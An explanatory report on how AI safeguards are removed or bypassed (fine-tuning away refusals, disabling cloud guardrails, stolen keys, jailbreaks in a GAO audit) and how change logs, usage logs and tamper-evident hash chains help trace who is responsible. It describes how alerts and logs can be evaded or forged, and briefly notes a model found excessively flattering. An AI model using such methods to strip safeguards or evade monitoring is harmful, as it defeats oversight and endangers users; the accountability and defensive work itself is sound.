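# Recording the removal of AI safeguards and tracing who was responsible

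## Safeguards, the ways they come off, and what a record must show

Companies that deploy an AI model use safeguards, which are any measures that limit what the model does, such as refusals learned in training, standing instructions, filters, access controls, and monitoring. Suppose a pharmacy chain's chatbot tells a customer to double her dose of a painkiller, and she ends up in hospital. The chain's engineers find that the filter on medical advice has been off for three weeks, and nobody remembers turning it off.

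Whether the pharmacy chain can get from there to a responsible party depends on what the provider, the deployer or any modifier recorded at the time. The provider supplies the model, the deployer (here the pharmacy chain) puts it to use, and a modifier is anyone who changes it after its release. One company can fill all three roles, but often doesn't.

### Where the safeguards sit

The deepest safeguards are in the model's weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests by adjusting these numbers, so every product that uses the model inherits the refusals.

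The ordinary software around the weights supplies the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's message. It also runs classifiers, automated filters that screen requests and answers. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists other things that can be monitored, including the hardware, the model's internal computations and the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before they answer. The account system is the outermost layer and controls who may log in, which models they may use and whether they keep their access.

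The same model can reach people with very different levels of safeguards. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, ran 420 multi-turn attacks on four chatbot products. For three of them, they compared the public app with the API, the technical connection through which other companies' software uses the model. The API usually comes with the fewest filters, some of them optional, while the app has the full set and ties it to a logged-in account. The full set adds much more protection in some products than in others. Meta AI, which they could test only as an app, blocks harmful requests with a classifier before the model can answer, and 5% of attacks on it succeeded. Attacks on Google's Gemini succeeded in 62% of runs through the API and 67% through the app, so the app's extra safeguards added essentially no protection.

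Developers deliberately use several independent layers of safeguards so that others remain when one fails, a strategy the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls defence-in-depth. The strategy is sensible, but it makes investigations harder because a product can lose a layer and still behave well for weeks. This is how the pharmacy's filter could stay off for so long unnoticed.

### Four ways safeguards fail

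A safeguard can be lost when someone alters the model's weights, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on additional data to adapt it to a task. Most fine-tuning has nothing to do with safety, yet Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point to evidence that harmless, commonly used datasets can erode a model's refusals. A modifier may therefore remove a safeguard without knowing it, and an honest record of the job would mention only the training data, such as customer-service transcripts. Deliberate removal can be cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for under $200 of computing. Whoever runs the training job can record it. On a provider's fine-tuning service, that is the provider,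 who handles both the data and the resulting model. If the job runs on a private machine, only the modifier can record it, and they may have good reason not to disclose it.

The software around the model is easier to change, and changing it doesn't alter the weights. An administrator can change a filter setting, or a developer can edit the system prompt or replace the wrapper, the program that passes messages to the model. In the workplace messaging service Slack, for example, administrators can set the content safety filters for AI features to "None", though Slack's other guardrails stay on. Whoever operates the software can record these changes. If the setting is in the provider's control panel, the provider can log each change and the account that made it. If the filter is the deployer's own code, the provider sees requests arriving much as before, so the pharmacy chain has to rely on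 its own records.

Stolen credentials and unapproved tools let people bypass access controls without changing the model or its settings. Requests made with a stolen key look like the customer's own. The provider can log every request, but under the customer's name, and the customer may notice nothing until the bill arrives. If the key is for the API, the thief also gets access where the filters are weakest. When an employee pastes company data into an unapproved chatbot, the chatbot's provider can log the conversation, but the employer has at most a network record of a connection to the site.

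Jailbreaking can bypass safeguards without modifying the system, using prompts designed to make it produce harmful content. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the tests triggered safeguards on all four platforms, but investigators still obtained usable attack-planning information from each in under 12 hours. GAO accepts that it ran too few trials to compare the platforms, but the result fits its earlier judgement, in *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards in place.

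The conversation itself is the useful record for explaining how a jailbreak worked. A log of configuration changes doesn't help, because it could be complete and accurate and still contain no entries for the day in question. Whoever runs the model is best placed to keep the conversation, since users see much less. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that two of the companies removed parts of the investigators' chat histories, and that the auditors could not determine whether a safety measure or an error was the cause.

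Safeguard removal is any change that switches off, weakens or bypasses a safeguard, whether or not anyone permitted it. Examples are altering weights, altering settings and getting around access controls. Jailbreaking does not count, because the safeguard was in place but failed. The distinction matters for blame because a deployer who left every filter on is in a different position from one who turned a filter off, even if the harmful answers are identical.

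### Permission, and whose machines

Safeguards are often removed for legitimate reasons. A security company, for example, may need a model to discuss malware that the ordinary version won't discuss. If the provider permits the removal for a named customer or purpose, it is an approved exemption. Slack's filter setting is a looser form of permission, because any workspace's administrators can change it without naming a purpose. Slack says they might do so because of internal policy, regional regulation, or filters that block legitimate work such as searching for security information.

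An approved exemption and an unsanctioned removal can both leave a system with its filter off, so an investigator can't tell them apart by inspecting the model or its settings. The investigator needs a record of who granted permission, to which account, for what purpose and until when. There may be two permissions to check, the vendor's and the employer's. For example, Slack lets an administrator choose "None", but the administrator's employer may have forbidden it.

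How much anyone can record also depends on whose machines run the model. A hosted model runs on a provider's computers, and customers send it requests. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. (People often call these models "open source", but most releases leave out the training data and pipeline.) *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million monthly downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It could stop distributing the model, but existing copies would still work.

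Tse and colleagues write that once the weights are out, developers also cannot monitor deployments or attribute a given instance of misuse to a source. Users can easily disable any external filter that came with the download, and thousands of versions with their refusals removed already circulate, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tools for tracing harmful models among its research priorities because prevention alone is not dependable once weights are public.

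The two categories overlap. A cloud company that runs an open-weight model for its customers can log as thoroughly as any other host, but the original developer cannot make it do so. Safeguards can be removed from hosted models too. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* also cites Zhan and colleagues, who removed a closed model's protections through the provider's own fine-tuning service. Because the provider ran that job, it could have kept the data and recorded the date.

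### Logs, flags and attestations

A log is a time-ordered record of events that an investigator uses to find out what happened and when. In the pharmacy case, the ideal entry would give the date and time, the account name, and the medical filter's change from on to off. Usage logs record requests and answers in the same way.

A flag is a mark on a model, account or device that shows whether its state has changed or looks suspect. A red warning on the chain's dashboard that the medical filter was off would have been a flag, and would probably have led someone to fix the problem on the first morning. A flag is weaker evidence than a log because the warning disappears if someone quietly turns the filter back on, leaving no record that the filter was ever off unless a log captured it.

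An attestation is a signed statement, usually rooted in hardware, of which software or model was running. It is for someone who wants to know what was running without taking the operator's word for it. A manager's signed letter stating that the filter was on is a declaration, and it is only as reliable as the manager's knowledge and honesty.

Trustworthy versions of all three rely on two cryptographic tools. The simpler is the hash, a short fingerprint that a standard calculation produces from a file or record. A widely used method, SHA-256, turns anything from a one-line log entry to hundreds of gigabytes of weights into 64 characters, and changing a single bit of the original produces a completely different 64. If someone recorded the hash of a model's weights on release day and the file in use today has the same hash, the weights are, for all practical purposes, identical. If the hashes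 differ, the file has changed, but the hashes don't show how. Converting the file to a more compact format changes the hash, and so does stripping out the refusals. A hash covers only the data it was calculated from, so turning off the pharmacy's filter, which was never in the weights file, would leave the hash of the weights unchanged.

A digital signature ties a record to whoever holds a particular private key. The signer keeps that key secret and publishes a mathematically linked public key. Software computes the signature from the private key and the record's hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the private key signed exactly this record. The check fails if anyone changes the record afterwards. In an attestation, the hardware hashes the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key that operators cannot normally extract. A valid signature shows only that a certain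 key signed certain content. The content may still be false, and the signer may have been a thief with a copy of the key.

### From the harm to the responsible party

Attribution means establishing which party's act led to an incident, as distinct from which model or account was involved. It comes apart into four links:

1. Which deployment produced the harm?
2. Was a safeguard missing at that time?
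3. Who removed it?
4. Did the removal cause the harm?

A deployment is a particular version of a model, with particular settings, in use for a particular purpose. The injured customer's screenshot establishes little about the deployment beyond the product's name. Even the model can be hard to identify. Steel and colleagues tested GPT-5.3-chat through OpenAI's API and found that the ChatGPT app was mostly serving a smaller model, GPT-5.3-mini, and sometimes the stronger GPT-5.5. With AI agents, which send emails or make purchases on someone's behalf, there may be no window to screenshot. Bengio and colleagues describe proposals to give each running instance its own identifier, but consider it too early to say whether the proposals will work at scale.

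Showing that a safeguard was missing in the past requires a record from that time, because the settings page shows only the current settings. The pharmacy needs the time of the conversation and the time of the change, from clocks that agree. A change log with no entries may mean either that nobody changed anything or that nobody was recording changes.

Investigators tracing who removed a safeguard usually start from an account name, which may not identify the person responsible. Several administrators may share a password, or a script may have made the change under a former employee's login. Even after identifying the right person, investigators must still establish whether that person had permission. Open-weight models are harder still to trace because, as Casper and colleagues note, they often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, across several jurisdictions. The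 firm that deployed the last version may never have heard of the modifier who weakened the model's refusals.

No log records whether removing a filter caused a harmful answer, because that depends on what the chatbot would have answered with the filter on. In the audit, attacks succeeded in 62% of runs through ChatGPT's API and 38% through its app. If the app were simply the API plus a layer of filters, and every attack that got past the filters would also have succeeded without them, the filters would have stopped 24 of every 62 harmful answers produced without them, or about 39%. An investigator with one such answer would have to conclude that the filters probably would not have stopped it. The audit does not support even that conclusion, because the app was serving different models, and Steel and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of the filters from the effect of the model.

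The better approach is to rerun the actual conversation. OpenAI did something similar after the GAO tests, replaying the requests behind 325 responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra. It reported generally more refusals and safer alternatives, though IBTimes UK notes that the GAO report did not independently verify this result. OpenAI was comparing an old model with a new one, whereas the pharmacy would need to run the same model with the filter on and with it off. It would also need to repeat each run many times, because a chatbot's answers to the same message can vary. It can do this only if somebody kept the customer's messages, the exact version of the model, the system prompt and a working copy of the filter.

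## Change logs and usage logs in hosted AI services

A hosted AI service can keep two kinds of log. The change log, which cloud companies usually call an audit log or activity log, records administrative changes such as creating a deployment or editing a filter. The usage log records prompts, outputs and the filter's decision on each.

Change logs in cloud services are small and usually on by default. Usage logs are large and contain a lot of other people's private information, so providers may leave them off, keep only a sample, or delete them after a few weeks.

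### One filter change, from request to alert

Suppose the pharmacy chain runs its chatbot on Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that rents out AI models. Bedrock groups its filters into sets called guardrails, which can block topics, words, harmful content and personal data. An administrator opens the chatbot's guardrail, deletes medical advice from the blocked topics and saves the change.

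Saving a change to a guardrail sends Bedrock a request named UpdateGuardrail. According to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, the logging service CloudTrail records management requests like this one by default. A typical entry includes the user name, access key, IP address, time to the second and details of the request. The customer can look up recent entries without any setup, but has to create a "trail" to keep an ongoing record.

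Security software then reads the log. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Deleted or Weakened* describes a detection rule that runs every five minutes. It searches for successful requests to update or delete a guardrail, or to replace or delete one that an organisation enforces centrally. A match raises a medium-severity alert. Elastic tells the analyst to identify the account, confirm that a change request exists, and read the logged request to see which policies it removed or weakened.

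The analyst has to do that last step because the rule, despite the word "Weakened" in its name, matches every successful update, including one that makes a guardrail stricter. It also doesn't match the creation of a new guardrail version, although Elastic describes this as a way to bring a weakened configuration into force.

To reconstruct the change afterwards, an investigator needs five things:

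| Field | Where to find it on AWS | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | User name, access key and IP address in the log entry | Several people share the login, or a thief has it |
| Time | Timestamp in the log entry | The chatbot's own records use a different clock |
| Old and new setting | The request for the new setting, an earlier entry or saved copy for the old one | Nobody kept the earlier version |
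| Affected deployment | The guardrail's identifier, plus a list of the applications that use it | The list is out of date |
| Approval | A change request, usually in a separate ticketing system | The ticket is missing or describes a different change |

The old setting can be hard to determine. A CloudTrail entry describes a single request, so it won't necessarily show what the request replaced, but for some events Microsoft's cloud, Azure, provides a change history that shows the resource before and after the change.

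An investigator who has both the old and new values still has to know what they mean. Azure's filters have thresholds named Low, Medium and High. In one table, Microsoft explains that Low flags everything of low severity and above, while High flags only the most severe content, which would make Low the strictest. But the same table labels Low "least restrictive" and High "most restrictive". An investigator who finds a change from Low to High in a log would be wise to test the filter before deciding whether somebody weakened it.

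Identifying the affected deployment is harder with agents. On Azure, an agent's guardrail completely overrides the guardrail of the model it runs on. In Microsoft's example, the model has a violence filter, but the agent's guardrail has no violence control for tool calls (the instructions an agent sends to other software), so Azure doesn't scan those calls for violence. An investigator who checked only the model would find its filter on and no changes in its history.

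A developer could bypass a guardrail without changing it by editing the chatbot's code so that its requests no longer specify one. This would leave no UpdateGuardrail entry. AWS has published a workflow that inspects logged model calls for signs of a guardrail and writes any call without one to a separate table. Because it checks individual requests, it can find these calls regardless of the guardrail's settings.

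### An alert rated "informational"

Palo Alto Networks' *AI safeguards were modified* describes a commercial alert that fires when a cloud identity (a user's or program's account) modifies AI safeguards on AWS or Azure. The company rates the alert "informational", or "low" if the modification is unusual. The "informational" rating seems low, given that the same document lists the attacker's possible goals as evading the model's restrictions and reaching sensitive data or banned topics. Elastic rates much the same event "medium".

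The low rating is defensible because most of these changes are legitimate. Splunk, which sells a similar product, warns that administrators delete guardrails during normal work, such as when they replace an outdated one or clean up after a test. It suggests an allowlist of administrators who do this regularly. Without such a list, staff would soon learn to ignore the alert.

But an allowlist exempts the people best placed to remove a filter by mistake, along with anyone who has stolen their logins. Palo Alto Networks instead uses a 30-day training period, presumably to establish what is normal for each customer. An administrator who edits filters every week may then look normal even when removing one that should have stayed. The pharmacy could have had a perfect log entry and a working alert and still gone three weeks without anyone reading either.

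### Recording what the filter decided

AWS logs ordinary model calls by default too, but its sample entry contains only the caller, the time, the model and some technical details, not the prompt or answer. To record the filter's decisions, the customer has to switch on another category of events and pay extra for it.

When that category is on, each entry identifies the guardrail and its version and lists what the guardrail found. In AWS's example, a violence filter blocks a message with high confidence and another filter blocks an email address. For the pharmacy, the version number alone could be valuable because it would link a conversation to a specific set of rules.

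The entries become ambiguous when several guardrails check the same message, such as when a company enforces one centrally and an application adds its own. AWS lists a finding for each guardrail but doesn't identify which guardrail produced it, and warns customers not to infer this from the order of the findings. So the event might show that a message was blocked without showing whether the pharmacy's own filter helped block it. AWS refers customers to a more detailed trace, where one is available.

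If a model streams its answer word by word, CloudTrail adds a second entry with the same event name and user when the answer ends, so a careless investigator could count one conversation twice.

Azure includes the content filter's decision in the response it sends to the customer's software. Microsoft also lets approved customers using OpenAI's models switch to an "annotate only" mode, in which the filter still labels content but doesn't block it. This mode removes a safeguard but leaves unusually good evidence. If the customer keeps the responses, an investigator can look up whether the filter flagged a harmful answer without rerunning the conversation. This would help the pharmacy only if one of the filter's categories covered bad dosage advice, and Azure's four main categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm.

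### Azure's exemptions and the 30-day limit

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company handles exemptions and retention. Microsoft filed it in a federal court in Virginia against members of Storm-2139, a network that used stolen customer keys to generate prohibited images. The complaint explains the protections on the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models.

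All customers could adjust the filters to some extent, but Microsoft gave full control only to "trusted customers" it had approved. Abuse monitoring ran separately from the filters. Classifiers labelled harmful content, other software looked for patterns across a customer's requests, and Microsoft employees could read the prompts and outputs that the system flagged. If they confirmed abuse, Microsoft emailed the customer and could suspend access.

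To support this monitoring, Microsoft stored all prompts and outputs for up to 30 days. It stored none from customers who had been approved to turn monitoring off and had done so.

Microsoft gave this account in a lawsuit where it had good reason to present its protections as strong. The passage on storage repeats almost word for word Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* as it stood in June 2024, so the two don't corroborate each other.

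Azure's OpenAI models now belong to a larger service called Foundry, and Microsoft no longer gives a number of days in the privacy terms. When its systems detect signs of abuse, Microsoft may select a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs for review. AI models usually review the sample first, without storing it. A separate store holds text for human reviewers.

This makes investigators less certain of what they will find. Under the old wording, they could expect the provider to have every conversation from the past month, unless the customer was exempt. Under the current wording, they can expect only that a suspicious conversation may be in a sample. Microsoft may not delete the rest immediately, but investigators can't rely on finding it.

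Abuse monitoring is also poorly suited to cases like the pharmacy's, because providers built it to catch people who misuse the service. The injured customer asked an innocent question about a painkiller and got a dangerous answer, and little in that exchange would trigger an abuse detector.

The change log may last longer than the record of the conversation. Microsoft keeps Azure's activity log for 90 days, and customers can't edit or delete entries in that time. Under the old terms, Microsoft stored conversations for up to 30 days. From day 31 to day 90, an investigator could therefore still find the change to the filter but not what the chatbot had said. After day 90, both would be gone unless the customer had exported copies.

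OpenAI adopted the same 30-day period for abuse monitoring on its own API in March 2023. Anthropic sets retention terms in its services agreements with customers. Both companies also offer some business customers zero-retention contracts, under which the provider agrees, with exceptions, not to keep prompts and outputs after returning the answer. These contracts don't in themselves loosen any filter.

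The records of a hosted AI service can be split between companies. When a customer uses Claude through Foundry, Anthropic runs the model and processes the prompts, while Microsoft manages identity and billing. An investigator may need Microsoft to identify an account and Anthropic to find out which prompts were sent from it.

### Whether the least restricted customers leave the fewest records

The worrying case is a customer whose filters are off and whose conversations nobody stores. Microsoft approves these exemptions separately, with one form for modifying guardrails and another for modifying abuse monitoring. A security company might get its filters turned off while Microsoft still reviews its suspicious prompts, and a law firm might keep its clients' files out of Microsoft's review store with every filter still on.

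Microsoft's published terms don't rule out a customer holding both exemptions, one from content filtering and one from abuse monitoring. They limit both forms to the same group, customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme. In the complaint, Microsoft describes the monitoring exemption as suited to sensitive data where harmful outputs or misuse are unlikely, whereas a customer who wants the filters off presumably expects to produce the kind of content they block. Still, a security company testing a hospital's systems could honestly make the case for both exemptions. The terms don't show how many customers hold both, so the size of the problem can't be judged from them.

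Even a customer with both exemptions leaves some trace. Microsoft has the customer's applications for them and its own decisions, and the activity log should still record changes to settings. Automated review may also continue without storing the data it reviews. If it detects severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can restrict the account or ask the customer to turn human review back on. Microsoft concedes that detection "may be less accurate" without human review.

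The weakness therefore mostly concerns the content of conversations. An investigator could establish that the filters were off, that Microsoft had permitted this, and which account was responsible for the deployment, and still be unable to produce any harmful answer the model gave. A stolen key makes the problem worse, because the thief can use the unfiltered model and the service doesn't store the conversations.

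Foundry marks the exemption in the customer's settings. When storage for abuse monitoring is off, the settings include a property called ContentLogging with the value "false"; when storage is on, the property doesn't appear. Customers can check this property to confirm that the exemption has taken effect, but it shows only the current state.

Providers could close much of the gap by turning filters off only for customers who leave monitoring on. Microsoft goes some way towards this by warning that some advanced models may have stricter criteria for turning monitoring off. The same condition would suit the programmes in which AI companies give vetted security researchers less restricted models. Vetting establishes who the researchers are and what they intend to do, but a usage log is needed to show what they did.

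Alternatively, the customer could keep the conversations. Microsoft lets Foundry customers opt in to storing prompts and responses in Purview, its compliance product, where they are available for audits and legal discovery. This suits a hospital or bank that can't let an outsider read its data. But the customer then controls the evidence and may also be the party at fault. Some other Foundry features also keep conversation histories, which customers can delete at any time.

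### The privacy objection and the replies to it

People type medical symptoms, legal problems and unreleased source code into hosted AI services. Microsoft acknowledges in a footnote to its complaint that some customers don't want it to process such data for abuse detection, or have no right to permit it. A month of all users' conversations is also an attractive target for hackers and for opponents in a lawsuit. The best argument for short retention is that providers can't leak or hand over data they have deleted.

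In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) want logs to contain as little personal content as possible, and warn against using logging as an excuse to surveil workers or users. They propose recording metadata, hashes and redacted summaries, with pointers to fuller logs under stricter access controls. Their demonstration software hashes each request and response and can store a short preview, which it can redact by default.

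A hash lets the pharmacy check evidence that somebody else kept. If the injured customer saved the exact text of the conversation, the pharmacy can hash her copy and compare the result with the hash in its log. A match shows that she hasn't altered the text, though a copy she retyped from a screenshot wouldn't match if it had even one extra space.

Hashes also protect privacy less well than they seem to. Nobody can reverse a hash, but anyone with access to the log can hash a likely question, such as "Can I take two of these?", and search for a match. Mixing a secret key into the calculation stops anyone without the key from guessing this way. If nobody saved the original text, the hash is nearly useless, because no one can read the text or replay it with the filter back on.

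Metadata alone (the time, account, model version, guardrail version and filter's findings) would identify the deployment and show whether the medical filter was active, without storing what the customer wrote. It wouldn't reveal whether the chatbot gave her dangerous advice. A reasonable compromise would be to keep metadata for a long time and content for a short time, and to stop deletion as soon as somebody reports harm. That last step protects only people who report harm before the content is deleted, which a customer in hospital may not do.

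### Logging approvals and waivers with the changes

Cloud change logs usually have no field for approval. Somebody may have authorised the pharmacy's filter change in an email or a ticket, or in a conversation by the coffee machine. Ojewale and colleagues propose to fix this with an audit trail that covers the model's whole life and puts human decisions in the same chronological record as technical events. They would log the following at each stage:

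- **Pretraining:** the sources and licences of the data, how the developer filtered it, the training configuration, and the evaluations used to justify release. Approvals to start training go in too, as do exceptions for particular data sources.
- **Choosing a model:** the exact version, where it came from, its licence restrictions, its intended and excluded uses, and who is responsible for it.
- **Adaptation and testing:** each fine-tuning run and its dataset, each version of the prompts, tools and safety policies with the person who changed them, the test results, and who authorised release under what conditions.
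- **Deployment:** which version went live, where and when, with which prompts and guardrails, and who can modify it or roll it back.
- **Operation:** the retention policy itself, guardrail activity, incidents, who investigated them, and what they decided.

Human decisions come in three types. An approval authorises something, such as a dataset or a wider rollout. A risk waiver permits a departure from a standard control for a limited time or purpose, so it is the natural place to record an approved exemption. In an attestation, a person declares something, for example that an evaluation is complete. Each entry records who made the decision, their reasons, the model or deployment it covers, any conditions, and the supporting documents.

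Because all the entries use the same identifiers for models, datasets and deployments, an investigator can list the recorded events for one chatbot in chronological order. Each entry also includes a hash of the previous one, which makes later tampering detectable. Companies that won't show each other their logs can exchange signed references to particular entries, along with a few harmless details such as version numbers.

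Recording waivers in the log could also make the "informational" alert much more useful. Suppose the pharmacy's log contained a waiver that allowed the medical filter to be off until Friday for testing. Software could ignore the change during the week and raise a serious alert on Saturday morning if the filter was still off. It could raise that alert immediately if someone changed the filter without a waiver. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a similar rule that would require a logged approval before any deployment of a high-risk system.

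Evidence so far suggests that the software is easy to build. The researchers wrote a small Python library that attaches to common training and serving tools, which they describe as a proof of concept covering only part of the design. They haven't tested it in a working organisation, and they call for field experiments on whether audit trails change anyone's behaviour. The library prompts people for a name and a reason, but it can't make them give the real reason or make a hurried administrator open it before switching off a filter.

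## Making a log that cannot be rewritten unnoticed

An administrator who switches off a filter may also be able to edit the log that records the change. Microsoft doesn't let customers change entries in Azure's activity log, but if the pharmacy chain runs the filter in its own software, the only record is on machines its administrators control.

A tamper-evident log can still be edited, but anyone who checks it afterwards can tell that it was changed. The methods are older than AI chatbots. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) traces them from the linked timestamps of Haber and Stornetta to the public logs that now list websites' security certificates. Recent systems for AI mostly combine these methods.

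### Chaining the entries

The simplest method stores a hash with each entry and includes the previous entry's hash in the calculation:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the text of entry number i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The first entry uses an agreed starting value, h₀. Suppose the pharmacy's log has three entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

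| | Entry | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 2 March, 09:00: medical filter enabled | h₁ = 7c1a |
| e₂ | 9 March, 17:42: medical filter disabled | h₂ = b3f0 |
| e₃ | 10 March, 08:15: chatbot updated to version 4 | h₃ = 52de |

After the customer's injury, the administrator changes the second entry to "medical filter tested". An auditor who recalculated its hash from 7c1a and the new text would get 09ab, which wouldn't match the stored b3f0, so the administrator replaces b3f0 with 09ab. The third entry then fails the same check, because hashing 09ab with the update notice gives e817, but the log has 52de. The administrator replaces 52de with e817, and the whole log is consistent again.

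A program could do the same to a million entries within seconds. But the forger can't keep the last hash the same, so anyone who wrote down 52de on 10 March can see that somebody has changed the log, even without a copy of the entries.

The chain also stays valid when someone cuts entries off the end, as *BioFirewall* (2026) points out in describing a biosecurity screening system for AI agents. If the administrator had deleted the second entry at 17:43, before the third existed, the log would have contained one entry with a correct hash. The checker therefore needs the latest hash and the number of entries from an independent source.

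Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured this weakness in a prototype that logs the actions of AI agents. They edited or deleted events at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The hash chain exposed the change at every position except the last, the log's final event, because no later entry contained that event's hash.

### Proving one entry out of a million

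To check the pharmacy's second entry against the latest hash, an auditor has to recalculate every hash after it. In a log of a million entries, that means obtaining the 999,998 later entries, many of them about other people. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains, called the root.

In a tree with four entries, the pharmacy can prove that e₂ is included by giving the auditor e₂, the hash of e₁, and the combined hash of e₃ and e₄. The auditor hashes e₂, combines the result with the hash of e₁, then combines that with the hash of e₃ and e₄, and checks whether the final hash matches the root.

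Doubling the number of entries in the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of a million entries needs a proof of 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. SHA-256 hashes are 32 bytes long, so the proof is 640 bytes. The auditor sees one entry and 20 hashes, and nobody else's data. A similar short proof can show that today's log begins with all of yesterday's entries, unchanged.

Checking a log with a Merkle tree takes little computation, but the log's owner can still alter an entry and build a new tree with a new root. In tests, Bindschaedler and colleagues caught changes to the final event once they sealed events into trees of 100, because the software had saved that event's hash when it sealed the batch. The simulated attacker changed the event but not the saved hashes, whereas an owner could change both.

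### Signing keys that the software erases

The administrator's forgery worked because anyone can calculate a hash. If the software signs each entry with a secret key, an administrator without the key can't produce valid signatures for a rewritten log. But the software needs the key to sign new entries, so an intruder who takes over the machine gets the key as well.

Forward-secure signing limits the damage by replacing the key regularly and erasing the old one. In a simple version, the software hashes each key to make the next, and uses key i to calculate a keyed fingerprint of entry i. An intruder who breaks in at the third entry finds only the third key. They can't forge the second entry because they would need the second key, and nobody can reverse the hash to recover it. An auditor who has kept the first key in a safe can derive all the others and check every entry.

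An intruder can still delete the latest entries along with their fingerprints. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) describes a known remedy, which is to keep a single fingerprint of the whole log so far. The software updates this fingerprint with every entry and discards the old value, so an intruder who removes the last ten entries can't recover the value that matched the shorter log.

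An intruder can crash the machine to make missing entries look like ordinary damage. The same paper's scheme renews a key at random intervals, which makes it harder to rewind the machine to a convincing earlier state. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) presents Nitro, a system designed to prevent truncation with only 48 bytes of secret data per processor core.

Erasing keys protects the log against somebody who breaks in later, but an administrator who set up the log and kept a copy of the first key could still rebuild it from the beginning with every fingerprint correct.

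### Leaving the latest hash with an outsider

The pharmacy could easily solve this by emailing its latest hash to an outside auditor every evening. If anyone later changed an entry made before that email, the recalculated hash would no longer match the auditor's copy. The auditor would learn almost nothing about the entries from the hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that an append-only log isn't enough if the operator also runs it, because everyone still has to trust the operator.

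A time-stamping authority provides more formal proof than the email. It signs the hash together with the time, which proves that the hash existed by then. A pharmacy using Amazon's Bedrock already has some outside protection, since AWS can supply signed hashes of CloudTrail's log files. This protects against a dishonest pharmacy administrator, but not in a dispute where AWS is a party.

An owner could also keep two logs and show one to the regulator and the other to an insurer, and both would pass every check. Seyedkazemi Ardebili addresses this by having several independent witnesses sign each checkpoint of the log, so that different auditors can't receive different histories. *Accountability of Things* (2023), which describes logging for smart devices, relies on many auditors who collect receipts, and at least one honest auditor has to see all the receipts.

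Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their hashes on a blockchain, a shared database that many computers maintain. They estimate that publishing one hash for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network and 3,000 times as much on Ethereum's main network. They measured the computing charges on a test network but assumed the prices. They recommend a public blockchain mainly for disputes between parties who never agreed on a neutral intermediary; otherwise, a time-stamping service or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler.

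Recording an event in the prototype takes 512 bytes and about 48 microseconds, compared with 272 bytes and 20 microseconds for ordinary logging. Most of the test events were simulated, and only 38 came from real agent runs.

With any method, the owner can rewrite whatever was logged since the last hash was published. Emailing a hash each evening leaves a window of a full day. At one event per second, publishing a hash every 1,000 events leaves a window of about 17 minutes, and publishing one every 100 events leaves 100 seconds.

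| What someone does | Hash chain only | With erased keys | With a hash held outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder alters an entry and recalculates the rest | Missed | Found, if the entry is older than the break-in | Found, if the entry is older than the last hash sent |
| The owner does this with a copy of the first key | Missed | Missed | Found, if the entry is older than the last hash sent |
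| An intruder cuts off the latest entries | Missed | Found, if a single fingerprint covers the whole log | Found, if the outside hash covers them |
| The owner shows two auditors different logs | Missed | Missed | Found, if they compare hashes or use the same witnesses |
| Someone writes a false entry at the start | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Nobody records the event | Missed | Missed | Missed |

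### False records and missing events

*AuditableLLM* (2025) shows how a correctly chained record can still be false. It describes software that logs each update to a model, including fine-tuning. Each record contains the type of update, the time, a hash of the change to the model's parameters, and the previous record's hash. In a test with a one-billion-parameter Llama model on a single workstation, logging added 3.4 milliseconds to each training step, a slowdown of 5.7%, and each record took up about 611 bytes.

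The researchers ran 20 trials each of deleting, reordering and corrupting records, and their checker caught every case. The trials didn't include a provider who recalculates all the later hashes, and the basic version doesn't leave a hash with any outside party.

The design also doesn't cover a provider who trains a model in private and then writes an entire fake history for it. A modifier could remove a model's refusals and log the job as routine customer-service training, with a correct hash of the parameter change.

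Leaving an event out is even easier than faking one. Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the latest hash can't expose an event that never entered the log. The proof compares two possible months in which an agent's log contains the same two emails, each with a valid approval. In one month the agent sent only those emails, and in the other it also sent an unapproved third email without logging it.

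The log, signatures and hashes are identical in both months, so a checker who sees nothing else has to reach the same verdict on both. But a person approved every email only in the first month. The only safe verdict is that the records don't show whether a person approved every email.
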